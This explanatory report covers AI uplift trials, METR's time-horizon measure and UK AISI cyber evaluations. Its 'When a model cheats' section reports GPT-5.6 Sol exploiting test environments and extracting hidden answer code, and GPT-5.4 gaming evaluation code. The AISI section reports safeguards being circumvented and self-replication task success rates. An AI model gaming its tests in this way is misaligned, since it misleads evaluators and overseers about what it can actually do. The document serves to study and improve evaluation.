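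Some of these problems may have little to do with laboratory work. But a September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cites an experiment in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. That ratio is well above the top of the interval in the laboratory trial, which suggests that gains on computer-based tasks don't carry over fully to laboratory work. The two experiments also differ in their models, tasks and measures, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from physical skill.

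### Precautions that came before the evidence

The team published its results on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. GPT-5, which participants had access to for the final two weeks, came out on 7 August 2025, so its evaluation lag in this trial was more than six months.

Developers had to decide on safeguards long before then. Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026), an anonymous blog post, quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026 on several companies that added safeguards to models they released in 2025. The companies' testing "could not rule out the possibility" that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. All of those releases came at least seven weeks before Hong and colleagues published, and any from the first half of 2025 came before the first laboratory session or within days of it.

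The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported a trial of its own. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, but did no laboratory work.

The later result doesn't show that it was a mistake for a company to add safeguards when it couldn't rule out substantial help. The trial reduced that uncertainty, but it didn't rule out a benefit of up to about 2.6 times per task for novices using mid-2025 models. It also didn't test experts, whom METR expects to be much harder to study. Safeguards take months to build, so METR advises companies to start before a trial shows that they are necessary.

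The trial changed some people's beliefs. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* found that forecasts of biological risk fell within a notably narrower range after people saw the result and each other's answers. Because they saw both, the trial result may not explain all of the narrowing.

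More than a year after its last session, the trial is still the main laboratory evidence, and the models it tested are several generations old. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI developer Reflection published in November 2026, says that the company's own laboratory trials are in their "early stages". For its Beam model, Reflection ran only a small planning exercise. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The exercise can't support that conclusion because every participant used a model, so there was no internet-only group for comparison. Reflection also acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier.

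The internet-only group's result is the part of the 2025 trial least likely to go out of date, because it doesn't depend on any AI model. Before the trial, experts disagreed about how much novices could do in a laboratory without AI. About 7% of the group completed the core sequence, and later teams can use that figure to plan their own trials.

### Experienced programmers with early-2025 tools

Software trials are easier to run because programmers can take part from their own desks and do work they would have done anyway. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial of 16 programmers. METR paid them $150 an hour to work on large, well-established open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average.

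This trial randomly assigned tasks to the two conditions, rather than people as in the biology trial. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for that task. Because every programmer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between them affected the results less, and 16 people could supply 246 comparable tasks. When they used AI, they mainly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

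The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%. Economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. This is a good reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much AI helps them, including Anthropic's surveys of its own staff.

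The 19% already includes a correction for task difficulty. In the raw figures, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the programmers had predicted that those tasks would be slightly harder anyway. Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

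Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the programmers knew them. Someone who has worked on the same code for five years has less to gain from an AI assistant that is new to it. The researchers warn against applying the result to smaller projects, unfamiliar code or later models. They published in July 2025, weeks after collecting the last data, so the result was unusually current when it appeared.

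### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer AI tools. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first study. For those ten, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

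METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part if it meant doing half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One programmer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part.

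Withholding tasks distorts the result. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the other half. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the true saving is 25%. But if the programmer submits only the tasks where AI makes no difference, METR will measure a saving of zero. The actual distortion is smaller if, as METR believes, only a minority of programmers and tasks were missing.

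Coding agents work on their own for long stretches, so programmers often did something else while an agent was running. Some then found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. Two later accounts misstate or leave out parts of these results. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged, although it went from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to taking 18% less time. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that METR could not repeat the study, but doesn't mention the 800 tasks. A reader of either could easily think the slowdown of early 2025 was the latest finding.

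### More code, but fewer extra releases

Researchers can avoid the problem of reluctant volunteers by studying records of past work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers and compared how their activity changed. Commits, or saved changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative rise was 140% once developers had interactive agents and 180% once they had autonomous ones.

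Much less of the extra activity turned into finished software. MIT Sloan's summary of the study gives increases of 50% in projects and 30% in releases. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. They attribute this to the other parts of the work that people still have to do, where AI is a poor substitute.

Code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes into the product, is probably one of those parts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that had set a "2x" mandate. The number of pull requests (proposed changes) rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and AI reviewed many of the rest. Since the study compares the company with its own past, hiring and other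 changes could also explain some of the growth.

| Source | What changed | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early-2025 tools | Time per task | 19% longer |
| METR follow-up, returning programmers | Time per task | 18% shorter |
| METR follow-up, new recruits | Time per task | 4% shorter |
| Demirer and colleagues, autonomous agents | Commits | 180% more |
| Demirer and colleagues, autonomous agents | Releases | 30% more |
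| *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* | Pull requests at one company | 3.1 times as many |

Better tools are the most likely reason the increase in commits grew from 40% to 180%, because the outcome and the method stayed the same. But the harness improved along with the model, so the figures don't isolate the effect of better models. The difference between 180% more commits and 30% more releases comes from counting different things in the same study, not from newer models.

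The change in METR's results, from 19% longer to 18% shorter, is harder to attribute. The tools were newer, but only ten of the original 16 programmers returned, the pay was lower and people chose their tasks differently. The two intervals also overlap slightly. The new recruits gained less than the returning programmers, even though the recruits' projects included smaller and newer ones, where Becker and colleagues would expect AI to help more. This suggests that better tools were not the whole explanation, but the intervals are so wide that the difference could be due to chance.

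METR's figures and the commit counts differ by more than they appear to, because the first measure time and the second measure output. If tasks take 18% less time, a developer can do about 1.22 (1/0.82) times as many. Even a 38% saving, the most favourable end of METR's interval, would allow only 1.61 times as many, whereas commits rose to 2.8 times their earlier level. Withheld tasks may explain some of the difference, but developers can also make more commits without accomplishing more, for example by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before the coin toss.

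### Faster trials and what they give up

METR proposes running a new biology trial about every six months. Companies would keep using benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show whether the benchmarks were still a good guide to what people could do. METR also suggests a rolling trial, in which organisers keep recruiting and give new participants the latest model. Adding a model is fairly cheap because most of the money goes on setting up the trial and finding participants.

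Organisers of a rolling trial would still have to assign some newcomers to the internet-only group. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether better results came from a better model or more capable recruits. They would also have fewer people for each model. Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely between models, which kept the group large but meant that the result doesn't apply to any particular model.

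Retesting only the decisive task would further reduce the number of participants needed. Cloning is a good candidate, because the models made obvious mistakes there that a newer model might not make. By a standard calculation, a trial with the same statistical test would need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from the internet group's 6.6% on the core sequence. Detecting a doubling from 18.4% on cloning would take about 70 per group, because success is less rare. But people who spent all their time on cloning would probably do better than those in 2025, who also had other tasks. The new trial would therefore need its own internet-only group, and it couldn't show whether novices can complete the whole sequence.

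Trials every six months would also be too slow for some decisions. METR limits its proposal to releases that a developer can partly reverse, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model that runs on the company's own servers. A warning six months later would come too late for a model that anyone can download.

For software, METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people agree to work without AI. It could also give everyone the same tasks, so that nobody could withhold any, but this would make the work less realistic. Another option is to randomly assign each programmer to use AI for every task or for none. Programmers could then no longer avoid random assignment for particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to join, and METR would need a larger sample to detect the same effect.

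## METR's time horizon: measuring models by the length of task they complete

Uplift trials are slow partly because researchers need people for every new model. To measure time horizons, METR times people once on a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to each new model. The result is a task length, such as "about five hours", which is easier to picture than an index score.

METR's time horizon has become one of the best-known measurements of AI. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as a non-profit with about 30 staff and reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study its chart for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down. METR gets most of its money from philanthropists, and the large AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash.

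### From human times to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. It has five steps.

1. Collect tasks. Kwa and colleagues used two existing sets, HCAST and RE-Bench, and wrote 66 shorter tasks. The tasks are mainly about software, and a program can score all of them.
2. Time people with relevant expertise on each task. The task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded. If nobody did, METR estimates it.
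3. Run each model on the tasks repeatedly and record how often it succeeds.
4. Fit a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
5. Read off the task lengths at which the curve passes 50% and 80%.

The formula for the curve is

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the time that people take, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the two formulas have the same form, with log₂ h in the place of capability and log₂ t in the place of difficulty. The important difference is that Epoch works out a benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores, whereas METR measures it by timing people.

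Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original tasks. Those two numbers are enough to draw the whole curve. For σ to equal 0.8, the expression in brackets times β must equal ln 4, or 1.39. The 50% horizon is 3.42 doublings longer than the 80% horizon, so

β = 1.39 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41.

A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than 289 minutes. Multiplying 2.27 by 0.41 gives about 0.92, and σ(0.92) is about 0.71, so the model should succeed at about 71% of one-hour tasks. The same calculation works for other task lengths.

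| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

With this slope, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. Because the decline is gradual, a model with a horizon of nearly five hours can fail at shorter tasks and succeed at longer ones. The hours measure how long a person would need for the task, not how long the model works. For anyone who needs a model to be right four times out of five, the 80% horizon is the more useful figure, and in this case it is less than a tenth as long.

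METR finds the doubling time by plotting the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon is 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one about every 3.7 months. Over the whole period from 2019, the doubling time was between six and seven months. The UK AI Security Institute has applied the same approach to cyber-attack tasks.

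### Three changes to the figures in five months

METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320 because METR changed the tasks, though the model stayed the same. In its February progress report, METR (2026) explains that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, which left little room to measure models more capable than the best ones. METR released a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It also moved its tests to Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

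METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old tasks. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and some of the oldest would have needed a different harness. Others had been far from the frontier when they came out. The new estimates mostly fell within the error ranges of the old ones. But when testers improve a test, they may be unable to update old results because the older models are no longer available.

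In March, METR corrected its statistical model, which cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours, a month after the model's release.

That correction was small compared with the remaining uncertainty. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR researcher David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't, to see where its success rate drops. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence about where its limit was.

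Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that there are few of the longest tasks and that METR has more often guessed how long they take humans instead of measuring it. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but the result still led her to call her January forecast for the end of 2026 much too conservative.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March, and on 8 May it added the model to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long, and it warned that they could not reliably measure longer horizons. A model twice as capable might therefore have received the same result.

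### When a model cheats

A month later, METR had a further problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. A program scores the tasks, and a model can sometimes satisfy it without doing the work. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol revealed the tests it would have to pass by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

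METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheats. For Sol, it also calculated the horizon under two other rules.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the interval in the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

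Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to use the model for work, since a program that only fools its tests is usually worthless. But it may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success assumes that Sol would have solved all of them, which is much less plausible. METR also notes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating is partly an elicitation problem.

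Cheating had made a smaller difference before. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, a largely AI-generated news item, reports that GPT-5.4 had a horizon of 5.7 hours by the normal rule and 13 hours with cheating allowed. That is a factor of 2.3, compared with at least 24 for Sol.

METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. The time horizon was meant to inform this judgment, but METR relied mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

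### How two other benchmarks stopped being informative

Just as METR ran out of tasks that were long enough, Epoch AI ran out of problems that models couldn't solve in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Three months earlier, Epoch had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43, so some of the earlier failures may have been due to mistakes in the test.

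SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, became unreliable before models reached the maximum score. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it no longer considered the benchmark a useful measure of coding ability. It had found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could inflate their scores. It had also audited 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the set, and found that at least 59% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

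METR reports results in human time rather than as a percentage, so in principle it can add longer tasks and keep the same scale. But the old and new results are comparable only if METR knows how long the new tasks take people, and finding that out gets more expensive as the tasks get longer. Someone who attempts a 40-hour task provides one measurement for a week's work, or none if the attempt fails.

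### How long METR's results take to appear

METR publishes some results within weeks of a model's release, much faster than most academics do. But its capacity is limited, so it can take longer over some models and skip others.

| Model | Public release | METR's result | Evaluation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 19 March 2025 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | By the end of November 2025 | 11 days at most |
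| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | By 3 January 2026 | 40 days at most |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | By 21 February 2026 | 16 days at most |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | None before METR's result | 8 May 2026 | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 78 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 59 days |

The lags marked "at most" are upper limits. The lag for Opus 4.5, for example, is counted to the date of AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode in which Rein explained what the model's horizon meant. Mythos Preview had no public release to count from, but at least five weeks passed between METR's test and its result.

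The lag for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was short because METR (2025) had early access and tested the model before its release. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

Such access comes with conditions. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. The same was true for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says OpenAI's review of the Sol evaluation did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warns the public not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight. A tester who waits for the public release avoids these conditions but publishes later.

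The lags at the bottom of the table are the longest, at two or three months, but they may not be typical because METR was rebuilding its test at the time. Still, when METR published, Claude Fable 5.2 had passed GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index 11 days earlier, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra three days earlier.

### The update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new results that METR published on 20 November. METR tested public models, concentrating on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research.

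Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks to the test that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and tasks that are more open-ended. The human times for the longer tasks are estimates.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a working week, and that this task length was still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.6 in the 78 days between GPT-6 Astra's release and the publication of the result.

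Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. In one, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

It is harder to say how badly the models did at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The ratings are more informative because they show that models improved during the year, even though their designs were still marginal.

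These results can't easily go on the same chart as the others, because METR's curve requires tasks that a model either passes or fails and that have a known human completion time. An expert's opinion of an evaluation design provides neither. Matt Putz, a contributor to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The contrast matters because developers can train models directly on tasks that a program can check. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training reinforces the approaches that score well. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability have risen faster since 2024, around when the first reasoning models came out. But those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much where correctness is harder to check.

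*How to game the METR plot* takes this argument further. When it was published, METR had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for leading models. Most were cyber-security exercises and machine-learning problems, and AI companies were already training their models for both kinds of work. Succeeding at one or two more of these tasks could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon, even if the model hadn't improved at anything else. The new tasks should help, provided that METR keeps adding kinds of work that companies haven't trained their models for.

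### How much depends on the human times

METR's scale depends on how long people take to complete each task, and its records of those times are imperfect. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed very few people and drew them from its own circles. If those people were unusually fast or slow, every task's length would be wrong.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to test how much such errors matter. METR treats each human completion time as exact, even when it is based on a few attempts or a guess. Accounting for that uncertainty widened the intervals around the models' horizons by 14%. METR also leaves failed attempts out of the average, although people who gave up might have needed much longer than those who finished. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

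A systematic error could have a larger effect. If the people METR timed were all faster or slower than typical, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that affects all tasks equally multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which moves the whole line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope.

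An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one without more data from METR. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, they would finish faster than typical experts, and the long tasks would look shorter than they are. METR would then understate the horizons of recent models, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. Guessed times for the longest tasks could cause the opposite error if they are too high.

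### Much shorter horizons on real research tasks

The most serious objection to the time horizon comes from data that AI companies have published about their own work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside two companies and compares it with the length that benchmarks would predict. His estimates are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate is higher than the company's own figure because he allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools.

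Naam bases his benchmark prediction on the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch's index. He predicts roughly nine hours at OpenAI, which is 33 times the observed length, and roughly six hours at Google, which is 41 times the observed length. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found a similar difference, with its models doing less well on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original set.

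METR has never claimed that its tasks are the same as real work, and Witkin quotes the original paper's list of differences. A program can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good.

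Part of the gap also comes from whose speed METR measures. It times generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that someone who knows the particular field well can be up to ten times as fast. A task that counts as ten hours on METR's scale might take an OpenAI researcher one hour. If the full factor of ten applies, the unexplained gap shrinks from 33 and 41 times to about three and four times. That is still large, but it damages the measure much less than Naam's headline figures do.

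OpenAI's data support Naam's claim that progress on real work is slower than benchmarks suggest at an 80% success rate, but much less clearly at 50%. OpenAI reports success rates for two bands of task length in March and October 2026. The table applies METR's formula to these rates, treating each task's length as the logarithmic midpoint of its band (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
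|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or doubled about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's update, but it is the same kind of growth. The 80% horizon barely changed because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve.

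The 80% figures are less reliable because they lie far outside the range of the data. Rounding in OpenAI's percentages alone could put the October figure anywhere between about 12 and 21 minutes, so the match between 16 minutes and Naam's adjusted figure is a coincidence. The same rounding would leave the 50% horizon, which needs much less extrapolation, between about 2 hours 6 minutes and 2 hours 20 minutes.

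Whether progress looks fast or slow depends partly on how reliable the AI has to be. A researcher who can check the results and discard the bad ones will care more about the 50% horizon. Naam's pessimism is more accurate for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

An AI agent's chance of success also depends on the kind of work. Between August and October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A single time horizon averages over such differences, so a company can't use METR's chart to tell how likely AI is to succeed at one particular kind of work.

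The company data also have weaknesses. The task lengths are estimates, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks. Employees choose which tasks to give the AI, and if they choose harder ones as models improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the models' ability. Google has published data for only one period, which isn't enough to show a trend. Naam notes that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed, and that it made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a review of Anthropic's internal data.

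Kinniment and colleagues' results on judgement tasks support Naam's view that AI does worse at open-ended work than at the tasks in the original chart. But METR chose those tasks itself, so the results can't show how often AI succeeds at the work researchers assign. METR could find out by taking a random sample of real tasks from a company, timing outside experts on them, and having the company's researchers judge the experts' and models' work without knowing which was which. METR would need the company's permission, and some of the tasks would take each expert a week.

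## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests and its revised forecasts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applies METR's time-horizon method to hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two new models had exceeded the faster trend before AISI published it in May.

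### Access by consent

AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began testing in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it has £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart will get about $10 million in 2026. The British figure may cover several years, but the gap is large even so.

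Britain has no major AI developer, so AISI depends on voluntary agreements with foreign ones. The government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere include commitments to work with AISI, which also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. The developer usually keeps the model on its own servers and lets AISI send tasks to it. AISI often can't retrain the model, which someone with their own copy could do. It tests a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development. Sometimes it gets the checkpoint before the public release, or with different safeguards from the public version.

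Testers can lose access to models for reasons unrelated to testing. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In a letter that month, AISI wrote that Anthropic had said only organisations in the US could use its Mythos 5.1 model. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

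AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that, for its first two years, the institute shared its results mainly with other parts of government and with AI companies. It published some tests of single models, such as one of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, but no account of how fast models were improving across its tests. Officials could therefore know about a jump in capability long before most researchers did.

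### The Frontier AI Trends Report

That changed on 18 December 2025 with AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The newest of these models came out in October 2025, so they were at least seven weeks old when the report appeared. The median leader on Epoch's index has held first place for about seven weeks.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
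|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (late 2025) |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on simplified tasks that a model would need to copy itself to other computers | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Expert time needed to get round one model's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours (another model, six months later) |

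In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete a cyber task meant for people with more than ten years' experience. Safeguards improved much less evenly than capabilities. AISI's staff found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested, and simple, widely known methods worked on some of them.

In biology, people with PhDs scored 38% on AISI's open-ended questions, and the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. AISI also found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts with only the internet. The benefit was smaller and much less certain in the laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, where novices had to carry out the work as well as plan it.

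AISI doesn't name the models in the report because it wanted to show trends rather than compare companies. Readers therefore can't check whether the best model has since lost its lead, or run a similar test on its successor, which makes the results hard to update. The charts may also make progress look slower than it was, because AISI plotted every model at its original release date, even when it had tested a later and possibly better version.

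### Short tasks and simulated networks

One of AISI's two measures of cyber ability is a set of short, self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Like METR, it calculates a time horizon from each model's success rates, but it focuses on the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

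AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, explains that the limit keeps results comparable over time. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

Keeping the tests comparable in this way means that the scores understate what models can do. In an earlier experiment, AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the harness for one model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. With the better harness, the model could reach a 25% success rate on about 13% of the tokens it had needed before. Scores under a token limit therefore depend on the harness as well as the model. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the limit probably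 makes progress look slower than it is.

The short exercises test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack on an organisation involves many steps across several computers. AISI therefore also builds simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. In one, The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a small company's network. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours. A second, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment. Models get up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit for the short exercises.

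AISI reports how often a model completes the whole network and how many steps it manages on average. The share of complete runs can jump after a small improvement. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of succeeding at each step, and a single failure ends the attempt. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is

p^32.

If *p* is 95%, the model finishes 19% of the time, rising to 52% at 98% and 72% at 99%. Real attacks don't follow this calculation exactly, because some steps are harder than others and a model can often try again. Still, the average number of steps completed is usually a more stable measure of progress than the number of complete runs.

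### From eight months to 4.7

The Trends Report estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models complete half the time was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI called this an "estimated upper bound", meaning that the true doubling time might be shorter. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated internally that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months at 80% reliability.

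A quantity that doubles every eight months grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, in a year, compared with 2^(12/4.7), or 5.9, if it doubles every 4.7 months. From the same starting point, the faster trend is about 2.1 times as high as the slower one after one year and 4.3 times as high after two. A time horizon of 16 minutes would grow in a year to 45 minutes on the slower trend and 94 minutes on the faster one.

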